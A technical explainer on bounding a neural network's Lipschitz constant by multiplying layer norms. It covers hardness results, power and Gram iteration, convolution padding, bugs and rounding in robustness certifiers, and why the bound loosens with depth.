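# Bounding a neural network's Lipschitz constant by multiplying layer norms, and how the bound is tightened

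## What is a Lipschitz constant, and why does multiplying layer norms bound it?

The Lipschitz constant of a function limits how fast its output can change as its input changes. If the constant is 3, moving any input by 0.1 moves the output by at most 0.3. The constant is named after the German mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz (1832–1903). Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, trace the inequality to his 1864 study of Fourier series. The inequality later became a textbook condition for a differential equation to have exactly one solution.

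If a neural network takes in the pixels of an image, for example, and outputs one score per class, a small Lipschitz constant means that a small change to the pixels can't change the scores much. The most obvious use of the constant is for robustness, but it also matters in training generative models and in theoretical bounds on how well a network does on data it has not seen. A robustness guarantee needs an estimate at least as large as the true constant, because the scores could change more than an underestimate implies. The guaranteed upper bound that takes the least computation is the product of one number per layer. It is usually too large, often by a lot, and most research on it is about reducing it without losing the guarantee.

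### Lengths, stretches and slopes

A vector norm measures length. The vector (3, 4) has Euclidean norm $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$. Other norms include the sum of the absolute values of the entries, which is 7 for this vector, and the largest absolute value, which is 4. A Lipschitz constant depends on the norm used to measure the inputs and outputs. Length here means Euclidean length unless another norm is named.

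The operator norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector:

$$\|M\|=\max_{v\neq 0}\frac{\|Mv\|}{\|v\|}.$$

The matrix that sends $(a,b)$ to $(b,3a)$ sends (1, 0) to (0, 3), which is three times as long, and (0, 1) to (1, 0), which has the same length. It stretches every other direction by a factor in between, so its operator norm is 3. For Euclidean length, the operator norm is called the spectral norm, and it equals the largest singular value. The singular values, here 3 and 1, are the stretch factors along a set of perpendicular input directions that the matrix sends to perpendicular output directions. The input direction stretched most, (1, 0), is the first right singular vector, and the direction it lands on, (0, 1), is the first left singular vector.

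Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, define the Lipschitz constant $L(f)$ as the smallest $L$ for which

$$\|f(x)-f(y)\|\le L\,\|x-y\|\quad\text{for all inputs } x,y.$$

The function $f(x_1,x_2)=\max(0,\,3x_1+4x_2)$ has a Lipschitz constant of 5. A step of length 1 from the origin to (0.6, 0.8) raises the output from 0 to 5, and no step of length 1 from any starting point changes it by more.

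The Jacobian of a function at a point is its matrix of partial derivatives there. For this example it is the row (3, 4) wherever $3x_1+4x_2$ is positive, and (0, 0) wherever it is negative. The larger of the two norms is 5, the same as the Lipschitz constant, and this holds in general. By Rademacher's theorem, a Lipschitz function has a Jacobian at almost every point, and its constant is the largest norm that the Jacobian takes (strictly, the supremum):

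$$L(f)=\sup_x\|J_f(x)\|.$$

*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives an elementary proof that the Lipschitz constant of a function made of flat pieces, such as a ReLU network, equals its largest gradient norm. The straight line from $x$ to $y$ crosses finitely many pieces, and on each piece the output changes by at most that piece's gradient norm times the distance covered there. The total change is therefore at most the largest gradient norm times the distance from $x$ to $y$. A short step along the gradient inside the steepest piece changes the output at exactly that rate, so the constant can't be smaller.

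### Two proofs of the norm product

A plain feedforward network with $K$ layers alternates affine maps with activations. It starts from the input $z_0=x$, computes $z_k$ for each layer $k$ from 1 to $K-1$, and ends with an affine map:

$$z_k=\rho_k\big(T_k(z_{k-1})\big),\qquad f(x)=T_K(z_{K-1}),\qquad\text{where } T_k(x)=M_kx+b_k.$$

Here $M_k$ is a weight matrix, $b_k$ a bias vector, and $\rho_k$ a fixed nonlinear function acting on each entry separately. The usual example is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones by 0. A convolution is also an affine map, with a large and highly structured matrix. The norm product is the bound

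$$L(f)\le\|M_K\|\cdot\|M_{K-1}\|\cdots\|M_1\|.$$

One proof composes Lipschitz maps. If $g$ has constant $L_g$ and $h$ has constant $L_h$, then

$$\|g(h(x))-g(h(y))\|\le L_g\|h(x)-h(y)\|\le L_gL_h\|x-y\|,$$

so the constant of a composition is at most the product of the constants. An affine layer has constant $\|M_k\|$, because the bias cancels in the difference $T_k(x)-T_k(y)=M_k(x-y)$. ReLU has constant 1, since setting negative numbers to zero never moves two numbers further apart. Multiplying along the network gives the bound.

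The other proof uses the chain rule. At an input $x$ where the network is differentiable,

$$J_f(x)=M_KD_{K-1}M_{K-1}\cdots D_1M_1,$$

where $D_k$ is the activation mask, the diagonal matrix of activation slopes at that input. For ReLU an entry is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. The norm of a product of matrices is at most the product of their norms, since each matrix stretches whatever it receives by at most its own norm. A mask with entries between 0 and 1 stretches nothing. So $\|J_f(x)\|$ is at most the norm product at every such $x$, and Rademacher's theorem turns this into a bound on $L(f)$.

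Both arguments give the same bound, but the chain rule makes it easier to see where it becomes loose. The masks depend on the input and on one another, but the norm product uses only the fact that no mask has norm above 1.

Both proofs require activations with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, such as ReLU, tanh and softplus. The popular smooth activations GELU and Swish exceed this limit, with constants of about 1.13 and 1.1 according to *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026). The bound for a network that uses either one must include its constant as an extra factor for each activation layer, so twelve layers of GELU multiply the bound by more than 4. The sigmoid's constant is 1/4, so using the value of 1 listed by Scaman and Virmaux gives a valid bound that is looser than necessary.

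### The tent network

A network with one input, two hidden ReLUs and one output already shows the slack:

$$t(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-2x).$$

Its graph is a tent, rising from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1/2$ and falling back to 0 at $x=1$. The slope is 2 on the left and −2 on the right, so the true Lipschitz constant is 2.

The weights into the hidden layer form the column (2, −2), which has norm $2\sqrt2$. The weights out of it form the row (−1, −1), which has norm $\sqrt2$. The product of these norms is 4, twice the true Lipschitz constant.

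The factor of 2 comes from counting the weights of a ReLU that is off. At any input other than 1/2, one hidden ReLU is on and the other is off. The mask therefore removes one entry of the column, reducing its length from $2\sqrt2$ to 2, and makes one entry of the row irrelevant, reducing its length from $\sqrt2$ to 1. The norm product includes both entries of each, so it gives $2\sqrt2 \cdot \sqrt2 = 4$ instead of $2 \cdot 1 = 2$.

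The bound also depends on which weights represent the function. Li, Liu and You (2026), in *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs*, write the same tent between 0 and 1 as $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1)$. The true constant is again 2, but the input weights are now (2, 2) and the output weights (1, −2), so the norm product is $2\sqrt2\times\sqrt5\approx6.3$. Two networks that agree on every input of interest can therefore get different bounds. Composing the tent $t$ with itself $r$ times gives the deeper tent networks, in which the overestimate compounds.

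### Where the bound came from

As far as Scaman and Virmaux know, the first such bound for neural networks appeared in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013). That paper drew attention to adversarial examples, which are images that a deep classifier gets wrong after changes too small for a person to see. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues used the norm product when they tried to explain these errors. If each layer can amplify a disturbance somewhat, a stack of layers might amplify an invisible disturbance enough to change the classifier's answer.

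Szegedy and colleagues computed a bound for each of the eight layers of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The bounds were 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5, 11, 3.12, 4 and 4. Their product is about 793,000. Under this bound, a perturbation of length 0.01 could move the output by almost 8,000.

Szegedy and colleagues acknowledged that a large upper bound is a weak explanation for adversarial examples, because it does not show that the network actually amplifies any input that much. A small bound would rule adversarial examples out, so they suggested penalizing the layer bounds during training, which is closer to how people use the norm product today.

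### Why not compute the constant exactly?

The exact constant is the largest Jacobian norm. A ReLU network has finitely many Jacobians, but there can be too many to check. A network with $n$ hidden neurons has up to $2^n$ combinations of on and off neurons, each of which can give a different Jacobian. Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing the constant is NP-hard even with a single hidden ReLU layer. An algorithm that computed it in time polynomial in the network's size would therefore give a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Almost nobody expects such an algorithm to exist.

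Their proof starts from a problem already known to be NP-hard. Given vectors $h_1,\dots,h_n$, choose a vector $\sigma$ with entries between 0 and 1 that maximizes

$$(h_1\cdot\sigma)^2+\cdots+(h_n\cdot\sigma)^2.$$

We now build a network whose first weight matrix has the $h_i$ as its columns and whose output weights are all 1. With activation mask $\mathrm{diag}(\sigma)$, its Jacobian is the row $(h_1\cdot\sigma,\dots,h_n\cdot\sigma)$, whose squared length is the quantity to maximize.

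ReLU masks contain only zeros and ones, while the original problem allows fractions. Allowing fractions doesn't raise the maximum, because a convex function on a cube reaches its maximum at a corner. A mask also counts only if some input produces it, so Scaman and Virmaux choose vectors that span the whole hidden space, which ensures that every pattern of signs at the hidden layer comes from some input. The squared Lipschitz constant of the network then equals the maximum of the optimization problem.

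*Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* (Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana, 2026) has a version that needs no such condition. For a network of the form $f(x)=\sum_r\mathrm{ReLU}(a_r\cdot x)$, the Lipschitz constant is the length of the longest vector you can get by summing a subset of the weight vectors $a_r$. Each ReLU is the larger of 0 and $a_r\cdot x$, so $f(x)$ is the largest value of $z\cdot x$ over all subset sums $z$. Moving from the origin in the direction of the longest $z$ raises the output at a rate of $\|z\|$. With weight vectors (3, 0), (−1, 2) and (0, −2), the longest of the eight subset sums is (3, −2), so the constant is $\sqrt{13}\approx3.6$, while the norm product is about 5.8. A network with a hundred neurons has $2^{100}$ subsets to check.

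Encoding a graph as a network shows the difficulty. Each edge of the graph becomes an input coordinate, and each vertex becomes a hidden neuron. The neuron's weights are +1 or −1 on the edges that touch its vertex, with opposite signs at the two ends of an edge, and 0 elsewhere. In the sum of the weight vectors for a set of vertices, the edges inside the set cancel, and each edge leaving the set contributes +1 or −1. The squared length of the sum therefore equals the number of edges between the set and the rest of the graph. Finding the longest sum solves MAX-CUT, the problem of splitting a graph's vertices into two groups with as many edges as possible between them. Li and colleagues use this encoding, with a slightly different output layer, to show that even estimating the constant to within 3 percent is NP-hard.

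Estimates rougher than three percent are feasible for networks with one hidden layer. *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness* (Wang, Prakriya and Jha, 2022) gives a polynomial-time method that comes within a factor of $\sqrt{\pi/2}\approx1.25$ of the all-masks bound, which is the largest Jacobian norm over every choice of masks, reachable or not. Having few inputs also helps, because with one hidden layer of $n$ neurons and $d$ inputs, listing all the flat pieces takes $n^{O(d)}$ time, which is practical for two inputs but not for an image.

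A second hidden layer removes any guarantee of this kind. As Froese and colleagues explain, approximating the constant within any multiplicative factor is then NP-hard. Deciding whether a network with one hidden layer ever gives a positive output is already NP-hard. Passing that output through one more ReLU gives a new network that is zero everywhere if the old output was never positive, and is not constant otherwise. Its Lipschitz constant is zero in the first case and positive in the second, so an estimate guaranteed to be within any fixed factor would distinguish the two. Unless P = NP, then, no polynomial-time upper bound, including the norm product, is guaranteed to stay within a fixed factor of the true constant on all networks. These are constructed worst cases, though, and trained networks may well be easier.

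### AutoLip: the same bound on any computation graph

Real networks often have branches that split and rejoin, so a bound for a plain chain of layers does not cover them. Scaman and Virmaux extended the norm product to any function that a program computes step by step, under the name AutoLip. Let step $k$ apply a function $g_k$ to the results of earlier steps. AutoLip starts with $L_0=1$ for the input and then computes

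$$L_k=\sum_{i<k}\max\|\partial_i g_k\|\;L_i,$$

where $\partial_i g_k$ is the derivative of step $k$ with respect to the result of step $i$. Constants multiply along a path and add where branches meet. On a plain network with 1-Lipschitz activations there is only one path, and AutoLip returns the norm product.

One worked example is $\ln(1+e^{x/2})+|x/2-\omega\sin x|$, where $\omega$ is positive. Halving $x$ has Lipschitz constant 1/2, and $\ln(1+e^u)$ never has slope above 1, so the first term contributes 1/2. In the second term, $x/2$ contributes 1/2 and $\omega\sin x$ contributes $\omega$, and taking the absolute value doesn't increase the constant. The bound for the whole function is therefore $1+\omega$. This bound is exact because at large $x$ where $\cos x=-1$, the first term has slope close to 1/2 and the second has slope $1/2+\omega$.

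The product $Wx$ is not Lipschitz as a function of both $W$ and $x$, because its slope in $x$ grows with $W$. AutoLip avoids this problem by treating everything that does not depend on the input, including the weights, as constant.

Luo and colleagues write the bound in closed form by multiplying the constants along each path from input to output and summing the products over all paths. Unrolling AutoLip's recursion already gives this sum, though they present it as a new result for networks with skip connections. The recursion is also the better way to compute it, because a network with twenty two-way branches in a row has over a million paths, and AutoLip handles them in one forward pass.

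Adding over branches also loosens the bound, because the sum doesn't account for cancellation between them. AutoLip returns 2 for the function $x-x$, which is zero everywhere.

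## How is each layer's norm computed, and can the result be too small?

Computing the norm product requires the spectral norm of every weight matrix. A singular value decomposition gives this norm to almost full precision but is slow on large matrices. *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues, 2023) reports a time of about 1.5 seconds on a GPU for a 2,000-by-1,000 matrix. Most code instead uses power iteration, which is much faster but approaches the spectral norm from below, so its estimate can be too small.

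### Power iteration by hand

Power iteration starts from a vector $v$, usually a random one. Each round multiplies $v$ by $M$, multiplies the result by the transpose $M^\top$, and rescales to length 1. The estimate is the stretch factor $\|Mv\|/\|v\|$. Take

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

It sends (1, 1) to (3, 3) and leaves (1, −1) where it is, so its singular values are 3 and 1. Start from (1, 0), which $M$ stretches by $\sqrt5\approx2.236$. Skipping the rescaling keeps the numbers whole:

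1. $M$ sends (1, 0) to (2, 1), and $M^\top$ sends that to (5, 4). The stretch factor of (5, 4) is 2.984.
2. $M$ sends (5, 4) to (14, 13), and $M^\top$ sends that to (41, 40). The stretch factor is now 2.9998.
3. $M$ sends (41, 40) to (122, 121), and $M^\top$ sends that to (365, 364). The stretch factor is now 2.999997.

The vector turns towards (1, 1), the direction that $M$ stretches most. To see how fast, write the starting vector as $a_1v_1+a_2v_2$, where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the right singular vectors. Each round multiplies the first part by $\sigma_1^2$ and the second by $\sigma_2^2$, so after $k$ rounds the estimate $\hat\sigma_k$ satisfies

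$$\hat\sigma_k^2=\frac{a_1^2\sigma_1^{4k}\cdot\sigma_1^2+a_2^2\sigma_2^{4k}\cdot\sigma_2^2}{a_1^2\sigma_1^{4k}+a_2^2\sigma_2^{4k}}.$$

This is a weighted average of $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$. Each round multiplies the ratio of the second weight to the first by $(\sigma_2/\sigma_1)^4$. That factor is 1/81 here, so the error fell quickly. If the second singular value were 99 percent of the first, the factor would be 0.96, and reducing the error tenfold would take 57 rounds.

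An average is never larger than its largest term, so the estimate can't exceed the spectral norm, but it can stay well below it. Starting from (1, −1), power iteration on this matrix returns 1 at every step, because the starting vector has no component along (1, 1). A random start avoids this with probability 1, but one nearly perpendicular to $v_1$ still delays convergence.

Large matrices have many singular values close to the largest. On random 2,000-by-1,000 Gaussian matrices, Delattre and colleagues found that, on average, the estimate was 3.3 percent too small after 10 rounds and 0.14 percent too small after 100. Some runs needed 5,000 rounds to reach the limit of numerical precision.

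These shortfalls multiply across layers. If the norm of each of twenty layers came out 3.3 percent too small, the product would be about half the true norm product. It might still exceed the network's Lipschitz constant, since the norm product is usually loose, but a product of unconverged estimates is not a proven upper bound. It can be good enough for training, where code often runs a single round per weight update, but a robustness guarantee needs a proven bound.

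### Running it on a convolution

A convolution's matrix $M$ is too large to store. For a layer with 64 input and 64 output channels on 224-by-224 images, the matrix has about $10^{13}$ entries, although a 3-by-3 kernel holds only 36,864 weights. Power iteration avoids storing the matrix because it uses only the products $Mv$ and $M^\top Mv$.

Scaman and Virmaux get both from automatic differentiation, the machinery that deep learning libraries already use to compute gradients. For an affine layer $f(x)=Mx+b$, define

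$$g(x)=\tfrac12\|f(x)-f(0)\|^2=\tfrac12\|Mx\|^2.$$

For an affine layer $f(x) = Mx + b$, subtracting $f(0)$ removes the bias, so $g(x) = \tfrac12\|f(x) - f(0)\|^2$ equals $\tfrac12\|Mx\|^2$. The gradient of $g$ is $M^\top Mx$, which is one round of power iteration before rescaling. In each round, the program runs the layer on $v$, subtracts $f(0)$, takes half the squared length of the result, computes its gradient with respect to $v$, and rescales. This works for any affine layer the autodiff library can differentiate, whatever its stride or padding. The estimate never exceeds the true norm, but it can still be too small.

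### Gram iteration and other bounds from above

Some upper bounds take almost no computation. The Frobenius norm $\|M\|_F$, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, also equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, so it is at least as large as the largest singular value. For the example matrix it is $\sqrt{10}\approx3.16$. The bound is much looser for real layers, which have many sizeable singular values. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) found that this bound and a similar closed form overestimate the norms of hidden layers by factors of 4 to 16. Over all the layers of a network, this made the product $10^4$ to $10^{10}$ times larger.

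Gram iteration, which Delattre and colleagues introduced in their 2023 paper, squares the matrix before taking the Frobenius norm. Set $A_0=M$ and $A_{k+1}=A_k^\top A_k$. Each step squares every singular value, so after $n$ steps

$$\|M\|=\|A_n\|^{1/2^n}\le\|A_n\|_F^{1/2^n}=\Big(\sum_i\sigma_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p},\qquad p=2^{n+1}.$$

As $p$ grows, the largest singular value dominates the sum. In the example, $A_1$ has rows (5, 4) and (4, 5). Its Frobenius norm is $\sqrt{82}$, and the square root of that gives a bound of 3.009. The next step gives 3.00006. Every step yields a valid upper bound, without a random start or waiting for convergence. The overshoot is largest when all the singular values are equal. For a matrix with 1,000 of them, the bound after ten steps is then too large by a factor of $1000^{1/2048}$, or 0.34 percent. On the Gaussian matrices, ten steps overshot by less than 0.001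 percent and took less than a fifth as long as 100 rounds of power iteration.

The entries grow quickly. Ten steps raise a singular value of 3 to the power 1,024, which is far too large for a 64-bit number. The algorithm therefore divides by the Frobenius norm at each step and undoes the scaling at the end. It also has to store and multiply whole matrices, so it can't be applied directly to the matrix of a large convolution.

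### Convolutions and their borders

With circular padding, an image wraps around, so the right-hand neighbour of the last pixel in a row is the first pixel in that row. A convolution then acts on each spatial frequency separately and mixes only the channels. For a layer with 64 input and 64 output channels on a 32-by-32 image, a Fourier transform turns one matrix with 65,536 rows into 1,024 separate 64-by-64 matrices, and the layer's norm is the largest of their norms. In 2019, Sedghi, Gupta and Long computed every singular value of these small matrices. In tests by Delattre and colleagues, their method took 185 seconds on all the convolutions of ResNet18, a standard image classifier. Gram iteration on the same matrices took 0.04 seconds and gave almost the same values.

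Most networks instead surround the image with zeros, and the norm computed for circular padding can then be too small. Consider a layer that replaces each of three pixels in a row by its right-hand neighbour minus itself. Its norm is $\sqrt3\approx1.73$ with circular padding, but 1.80 with a zero after the last pixel. The circular norm is lower because the kernel most amplifies patterns that change sign at every pixel, and such a pattern doesn't fit into a circle of three pixels. Similarly, one layer of ResNet18 has a norm of 4.39 under circular padding, but 100 rounds of power iteration, which doesn't overestimate the norm, gave 4.41 under zero padding.

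For most other ResNet18 layers, the circular value was equal to the zero-padding reference or slightly larger. The product of the circular values over a whole network was between 1.14 and 1.92 times the product of the reference values. The reference values also came from 100 rounds of power iteration, so some of the gap may be because they were underestimated.

Delattre, Barthélemy and Allauzen (2024), in *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings*, propose a correction. After $t-1$ Gram steps on a $k$-by-$k$ kernel and an $n$-by-$n$ image, they multiply the circular bound by

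$$\Big(\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\Big)^{1/2^t},\qquad \alpha=\frac{2^t\lfloor k/2\rfloor}{n}.$$

For a 3-by-3 kernel, a 224-by-224 image and $t=6$, the correction adds 0.5 percent. But the proof seems to omit a factor of two from $\alpha$. It uses a theorem about trigonometric polynomials in which $\alpha$ is twice the degree divided by $n$, and applies it to a polynomial of degree $2^t\lfloor k/2\rfloor$. Doubling $\alpha$ raises the correction in this example to 1.3 percent.

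The missing factor matters for a companion theorem that uses the same $\alpha$ to extend a bound from small circular images to large ones. For example, the 3-by-3 kernel formed by multiplying the column $(-2,1,-2)/3$ by the row $(-2,1,-2)/3$ has norm 1 on a circular 3-by-3 image and $25/9\approx2.8$ on a circular 6-by-6 one, but the published formula with $t=1$ gives a bound of only 1.7 for the larger image. This example doesn't refute the zero-padding formula, but the printed proof doesn't establish it.

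The same paper has a second method that avoids Fourier transforms. It runs Gram iteration on the kernel, correlating it with itself at each step, then sums the absolute values of the kernel entries for each channel and takes the largest sum. This bounds the convolution on an infinite image, and the bound also holds for a finite image padded with zeros, because restricting the image can't increase the stretch. In the three-pixel example, one step turns the kernel (−1, 1) into (−1, 2, −1). The absolute values sum to 4, and the square root gives a bound of 2, which is above the true norm of 1.80. On random kernels small enough to write out the full matrix, Delattre and colleagues found this method the most accurate of those they tested, while 100 rounds of power iteration gave values below the true norm.

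A cheaper approach reshapes the kernel into a matrix with one row per output channel and one column for each input channel and kernel position, and computes that matrix's norm. By itself this is not a bound. The reshaped matrix in the example is the row (−1, 1), with norm 1.41, which is too small. The matrix acts on patches of the image, and a $k$-by-$k$ kernel can use each pixel in up to $k^2$ patches, so multiplying the reshaped norm by $k$ gives a guaranteed bound. (In one dimension the factor is $\sqrt k$, which gives 2 here.)

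Singla and Feizi's 2021 refinement takes the smallest of four such bounds. Delattre and colleagues found that the product of these bounds over all of ResNet18 was 88 times the zero-padding reference. For one layer, however, the method returned 2.03 when the reference was 2.05, because it used power iteration to compute the norms of the reshaped matrices. Power iteration approaches a norm from below, so the result may be too small even though the formula itself gives an upper bound.

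### Bugs, rounding and verified certifiers

A robustness certificate for an input is a proof that no perturbation of size up to $\varepsilon$ changes the predicted class. A Lipschitz-based certifier issues a certificate if the top score exceeds every other score by more than $\varepsilon$ times a Lipschitz bound on the difference between the two scores. If the bound is too small, the certificate can be false.

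Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found three such failures in the certifier that Leino, Wang and Fredrikson had released with their 2021 work on globally robust networks. One was in power iteration, where the code added $10^{-9}$ to the vector's length before rescaling to avoid dividing by zero. With a single weight of $10^{-5}$, the vector's length after one round is $10^{-10}$. The added constant is ten times larger than that, so the vector shrinks every round. The code returned a norm of $9.4\times10^{-6}$, below the true $10^{-5}$.

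An attacker can exploit this without changing what the network does. Tobler and colleagues repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer of an ordinary digit classifier and doubled those of the last. At $\varepsilon=1.58$ the certifier reported a certified accuracy of 98.42 percent, yet they found successful attacks on 8,682 of the 10,000 test images. In the other two failures, the certifier mishandled ties by certifying any output whose scores were all equal, and rounding reduced the Lipschitz bounds of networks with tiny weights to zero.

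Their replacement uses Gram iteration in exact fractions. It truncates numbers to 16 decimal places to keep them manageable and adds the measured error to the bound. It computes square roots with Heron's method, $r\leftarrow(r+x/r)/2$, which approaches $\sqrt x$ from above. The program verifier Dafny checked that the code issues a certificate only if the network, computed in exact arithmetic, is robust at that input. The proof takes a few facts of linear algebra as axioms, including $\|M^\top M\|=\|M\|^2$ and $\|M\|\le\|M\|_F$, and covers dense ReLU networks without biases. On a digit classifier with eight hidden layers, the verified program certified 95.74 percent of test images and the unverified one 95.76 percent, so little tightness was lost. But computing the norms took 17 minutes for that network and 19 hours for one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

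Murray cut the CIFAR-10 time to 19.5 seconds by doing the matrix products in ordinary 64-bit arithmetic. The algorithm adds a proven limit on each product's rounding error to the bound before taking the square root. The proof assistant Rocq checked the proof that the result is never below the true norm. The Python program that runs the method is unverified, though it reproduced the reference outputs of the Dafny certifier.

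The first two rows below give times and errors for the Gaussian matrices. The next two give times for all the convolutions of ResNet18, and the last two for the CIFAR-10 network.

| Method | Time | Accuracy | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power iteration, 100 rounds | 10 ms | 0.14% too small | Lower bound only |
| Gram iteration, 10 steps | 2 ms | under 0.001% too large | Upper bound, apart from rounding |
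| Fourier transform and Gram iteration | 0.04 s | near-exact for circular padding | Upper bound for circular padding, apart from rounding |
| Reshaped kernels and power iteration | 0.5 s | product 88 times the reference | None, unless the small norms are bounded from above |
| Gram iteration in exact fractions | 19 hours | near-exact | Verified program |
| Gram iteration with tracked rounding | 19.5 s | within $4\times10^{-11}$ of the row above | Verified method, unverified program |

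Mistakes outside the norm computation can also invalidate the product. Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues (2025) report that tests for *Orthogonium*, their library of 1-Lipschitz layers, caught a published activation that was missing a factor of $1/\sqrt2$. Its Lipschitz constant was $\sqrt2$ instead of 1, so ten such activations could make a supposedly 1-Lipschitz network 32 times as sensitive as claimed. Passing such tests doesn't prove a bound. The library accepts singular values that are off by up to 0.005, an error that could compound to about 10 percent over twenty layers.

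### When the network itself rounds

Even a correct Lipschitz bound applies to a network computed in exact arithmetic, but real networks round at every operation. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, found adversarial inputs inside certified radii that rounding had made too large. To fix this, they proposed interval arithmetic, which carries a lower and an upper limit through each calculation. This accounts for rounding errors in the certifier's calculations, but not for those in the network's own.

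The looseness of the norm product does not always absorb such small errors. Murray found false certificates from the Dafny-verified certifier for all three image classifiers tried, with the networks running in 32-bit arithmetic. They occurred at radii between about $4\times10^{-8}$ and $2\times10^{-6}$, far too small to matter in practice. A search over the test images at the usual radii found none.

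The result changed when an attacker could choose the weights. Murray added a bias of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the digit classifier and subtracted its effect at the output. In exact arithmetic the two nearly cancel, and biases don't enter the norm product, so the certifier's calculations were almost unchanged. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, adding such a large number rounds away small digits that carry the signal. The network still classified 98.33 percent of test images correctly, but 24 of its 9,549 certificates at $\varepsilon=0.3$ were false. The same method produced at least 204 false certificates on a clothing classifier and 370 on the CIFAR-10 network.

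A larger Lipschitz constant can't fix this, because the rounded network isn't Lipschitz. Two inputs can be arbitrarily close and still produce rounded outputs a fixed distance apart. Murray's certifier therefore keeps the exact network's constant and requires the score gap to exceed $L\varepsilon+E$, where $L$ bounds how fast the gap can change and $E$ bounds the total effect of rounding at the input and anywhere within $\varepsilon$ of it. The certifier rejected every false certificate the searches had found.

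The extra term slightly lowers the certified share of test images on the digit classifier, from 95.74 to 95.50 percent. On CIFAR-10 the share falls from 46.1 to 18.9 percent, because the rounding bound grows with the length of the input and these inputs are long compared with $\varepsilon$. Running the network again in 64-bit arithmetic to measure part of the rounding error, instead of assuming the worst case, raises the share to 33 percent.

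## Why does the norm product loosen with depth?

Even if every layer norm is exact, the norm product is usually larger than the network's true Lipschitz constant, and the excess tends to grow with depth. Multiplying the norms assumes that a change in the input leaves each layer in the direction that the next layer stretches most, and that no activation shrinks it along the way. Real networks rarely meet these conditions, and the overestimates from each layer multiply.

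### Three sources of slack

The norm product loosens with depth partly because layers can be misaligned. The matrix from earlier that sends $(a,b)$ to $(b,3a)$ has norm 3. Applying it twice sends $(a,b)$ to $(3a,3b)$, so two such layers together also have norm 3, while their norm product is 9. The input that the first layer stretches most comes out along $(0,1)$, a direction the second layer doesn't stretch. Twenty of these layers have a true constant of $3^{10}$, about 59,000, and a norm product of $3^{20}$, about 3.5 billion. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) corrects for this with a factor of at most 1 for neighbouring layers, which approximates how well their dominant directions line up.

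ReLUs loosen the bound further by switching neurons off. In the tent $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-2x)$, one hidden neuron is off at every input, so the slope is 2 in size, while the norm product is 4. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the norm product holds for any 1-Lipschitz activation, so it doesn't use the fact that ReLU's slope stays between 0 and 1. The absolute value is also 1-Lipschitz, with slopes −1 and 1, and replacing each ReLU in the tent with it gives $1-2|2x-1|$, whose slope is 4 in size. Any bound below 4 for the tent must therefore use some property of ReLU that the absolute value lacks.

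The effects of misalignment and deletion can't always be separated. The tent's input column (2, −2) and output row (−1, −1) are perpendicular, so without ReLUs the two neurons' contributions would cancel completely. When a ReLU switches one neuron off, the other's contribution remains, and the absolute slope rises from 0 to 2.

Even a bound that takes deletion into account can be loose if it allows masks that no input produces. Changing one output weight of the tent gives $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(1-2x)$, which is the straight line $2-2x$. The true constant is still 2, and the layer norms are unchanged, so their product is still 4. A mask with both neurons on would give a slope of −4, but the two are never on together. The all-masks bound includes that mask and so gives 4, whereas for the original tent it gives the exact value, 2.

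In larger networks, most combinations of masks are unreachable. A network with 10 inputs and three hidden layers of 100 neurons has $2^{300}$ combinations, or about $10^{90}$. At most about $10^{46}$ of them can occur, according to a counting bound used in *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (Dirksen, Finke and colleagues, 2025).

The true constant is at most the all-masks bound, which is at most the norm product. In *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, Pintore and Després (2024) compared the two bounds on 1,000 random networks small enough to try every mask, each with 8 inputs, hidden layers of 10 and 6 ReLUs, and 3 outputs. With vectors measured by their largest entry, the all-masks bound averaged 14 percent of the norm product and never exceeded 28 percent. Misalignment and deletion therefore made the norm product at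 least 3.6 times too large with only three weight layers.

### A constant loss per layer compounds exponentially

Suppose each layer stretches the signal 10 percent less than its norm allows. After fifty layers, the norm product is too large by a factor of $1/0.9^{50}$, or about 194. At 50 percent less per layer, the factor is about $10^{15}$.

In the tent networks, each added copy of the tent exactly doubles the ratio of the norm product to the true Lipschitz constant. One tent has slopes of 2 and −2, so by the chain rule, composing $r$ copies gives slopes of $2^r$ and $-2^r$, and the true Lipschitz constant is $2^r$. Between 0 and 1, the graph zigzags between heights 0 and 1, with $2^{r-1}$ peaks.

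Each copy multiplies the norm product by $2\sqrt2\times\sqrt2=4$, so the product for $r$ copies is $4^r$. This is too large by a factor of $2^r$, which is 1,024 for ten copies and about a million for twenty.

Where two copies meet, the output layer of one feeds directly into the input layer of the next, and we can merge these two affine layers into one. This doesn't help here. The merged matrix is

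$$\begin{pmatrix}2\\-2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}-1&-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}-2&-2\\2&2\end{pmatrix},$$

which also has norm 4. The product over the merged network is $2\sqrt2\cdot4^{r-1}\cdot\sqrt2=4^r$, as before.

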